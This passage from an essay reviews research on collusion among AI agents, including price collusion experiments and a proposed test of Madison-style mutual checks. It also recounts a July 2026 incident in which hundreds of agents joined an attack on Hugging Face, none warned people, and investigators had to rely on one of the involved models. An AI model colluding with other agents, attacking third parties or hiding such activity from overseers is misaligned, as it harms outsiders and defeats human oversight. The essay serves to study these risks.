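Differences between sellers make collusion harder to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level, but that collusion weakened when one gave less weight to future profit. When a language model faced a simpler learning program, the two did not sustain collusion within 1,000 rounds. This supports Drexler's argument about diversity, although collusion failed partly because the simpler program could not interpret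 the language model's signals, which more capable agents might learn to do.

Rules that the system enforces also seem to work better than instructions. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling agents not to collude was unreliable but an enforced rule worked, and another in which agents colluded less when they would lose a deposit if caught.

### The July 2026 incident

Agents have also cooperated against the interests of others outside designed experiments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July incident that Törnberg recounts. In that incident, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some agents risked their own success to get information for the group.

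*The Hugging Face Incident*, an independent explainer, counts at least twenty agents that questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating, and three that considered warning people. The investigators found no evidence that any of them tried to warn anyone.

Nobody had offered these agents anything for reporting one another, and most of the activity came from a single internal model, according to Greenblatt (2026). The incident therefore does not test Madison's mechanism, but it is a strong reason not to rely on similar agents to report one another unprompted.

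The investigation was not fully independent of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that the investigators relied heavily on one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, because there was too much material for people to read. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines opposed interests, power to block and a gain from collusion.

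| Study | Opposed interests | Agents can block one another | Gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | No | In some arrangements | No |
| Waites | No | Yes, by withholding approval | No |
| Marsden and colleagues | No | No, the ledger does | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | No, the judge decides | No |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* | Partly | No | Yes |

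The missing design could follow the budget model of Persson and colleagues, with one agent acting as the president and another as the legislature. Developers would train the two agents separately and reward them for different results.

An experimenter could measure how much two agents take from a shared budget when each can draw on it alone, then when both must consent, and finally when they can also exchange private messages and payments. Madison's mechanism would gain support if the agents took less once both had to consent and continued to take less after they could make deals. If they began taking more again, they would have found it more profitable to share the money than to guard it from each other.

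The experiment would also need agents that take money when nothing stops them. Developers train most current models to be helpful and honest, so a pair of them might take nothing whatever the rules were. To rule this out, the experimenter would first have to give one agent control of the whole budget and see whether it takes any of the money.
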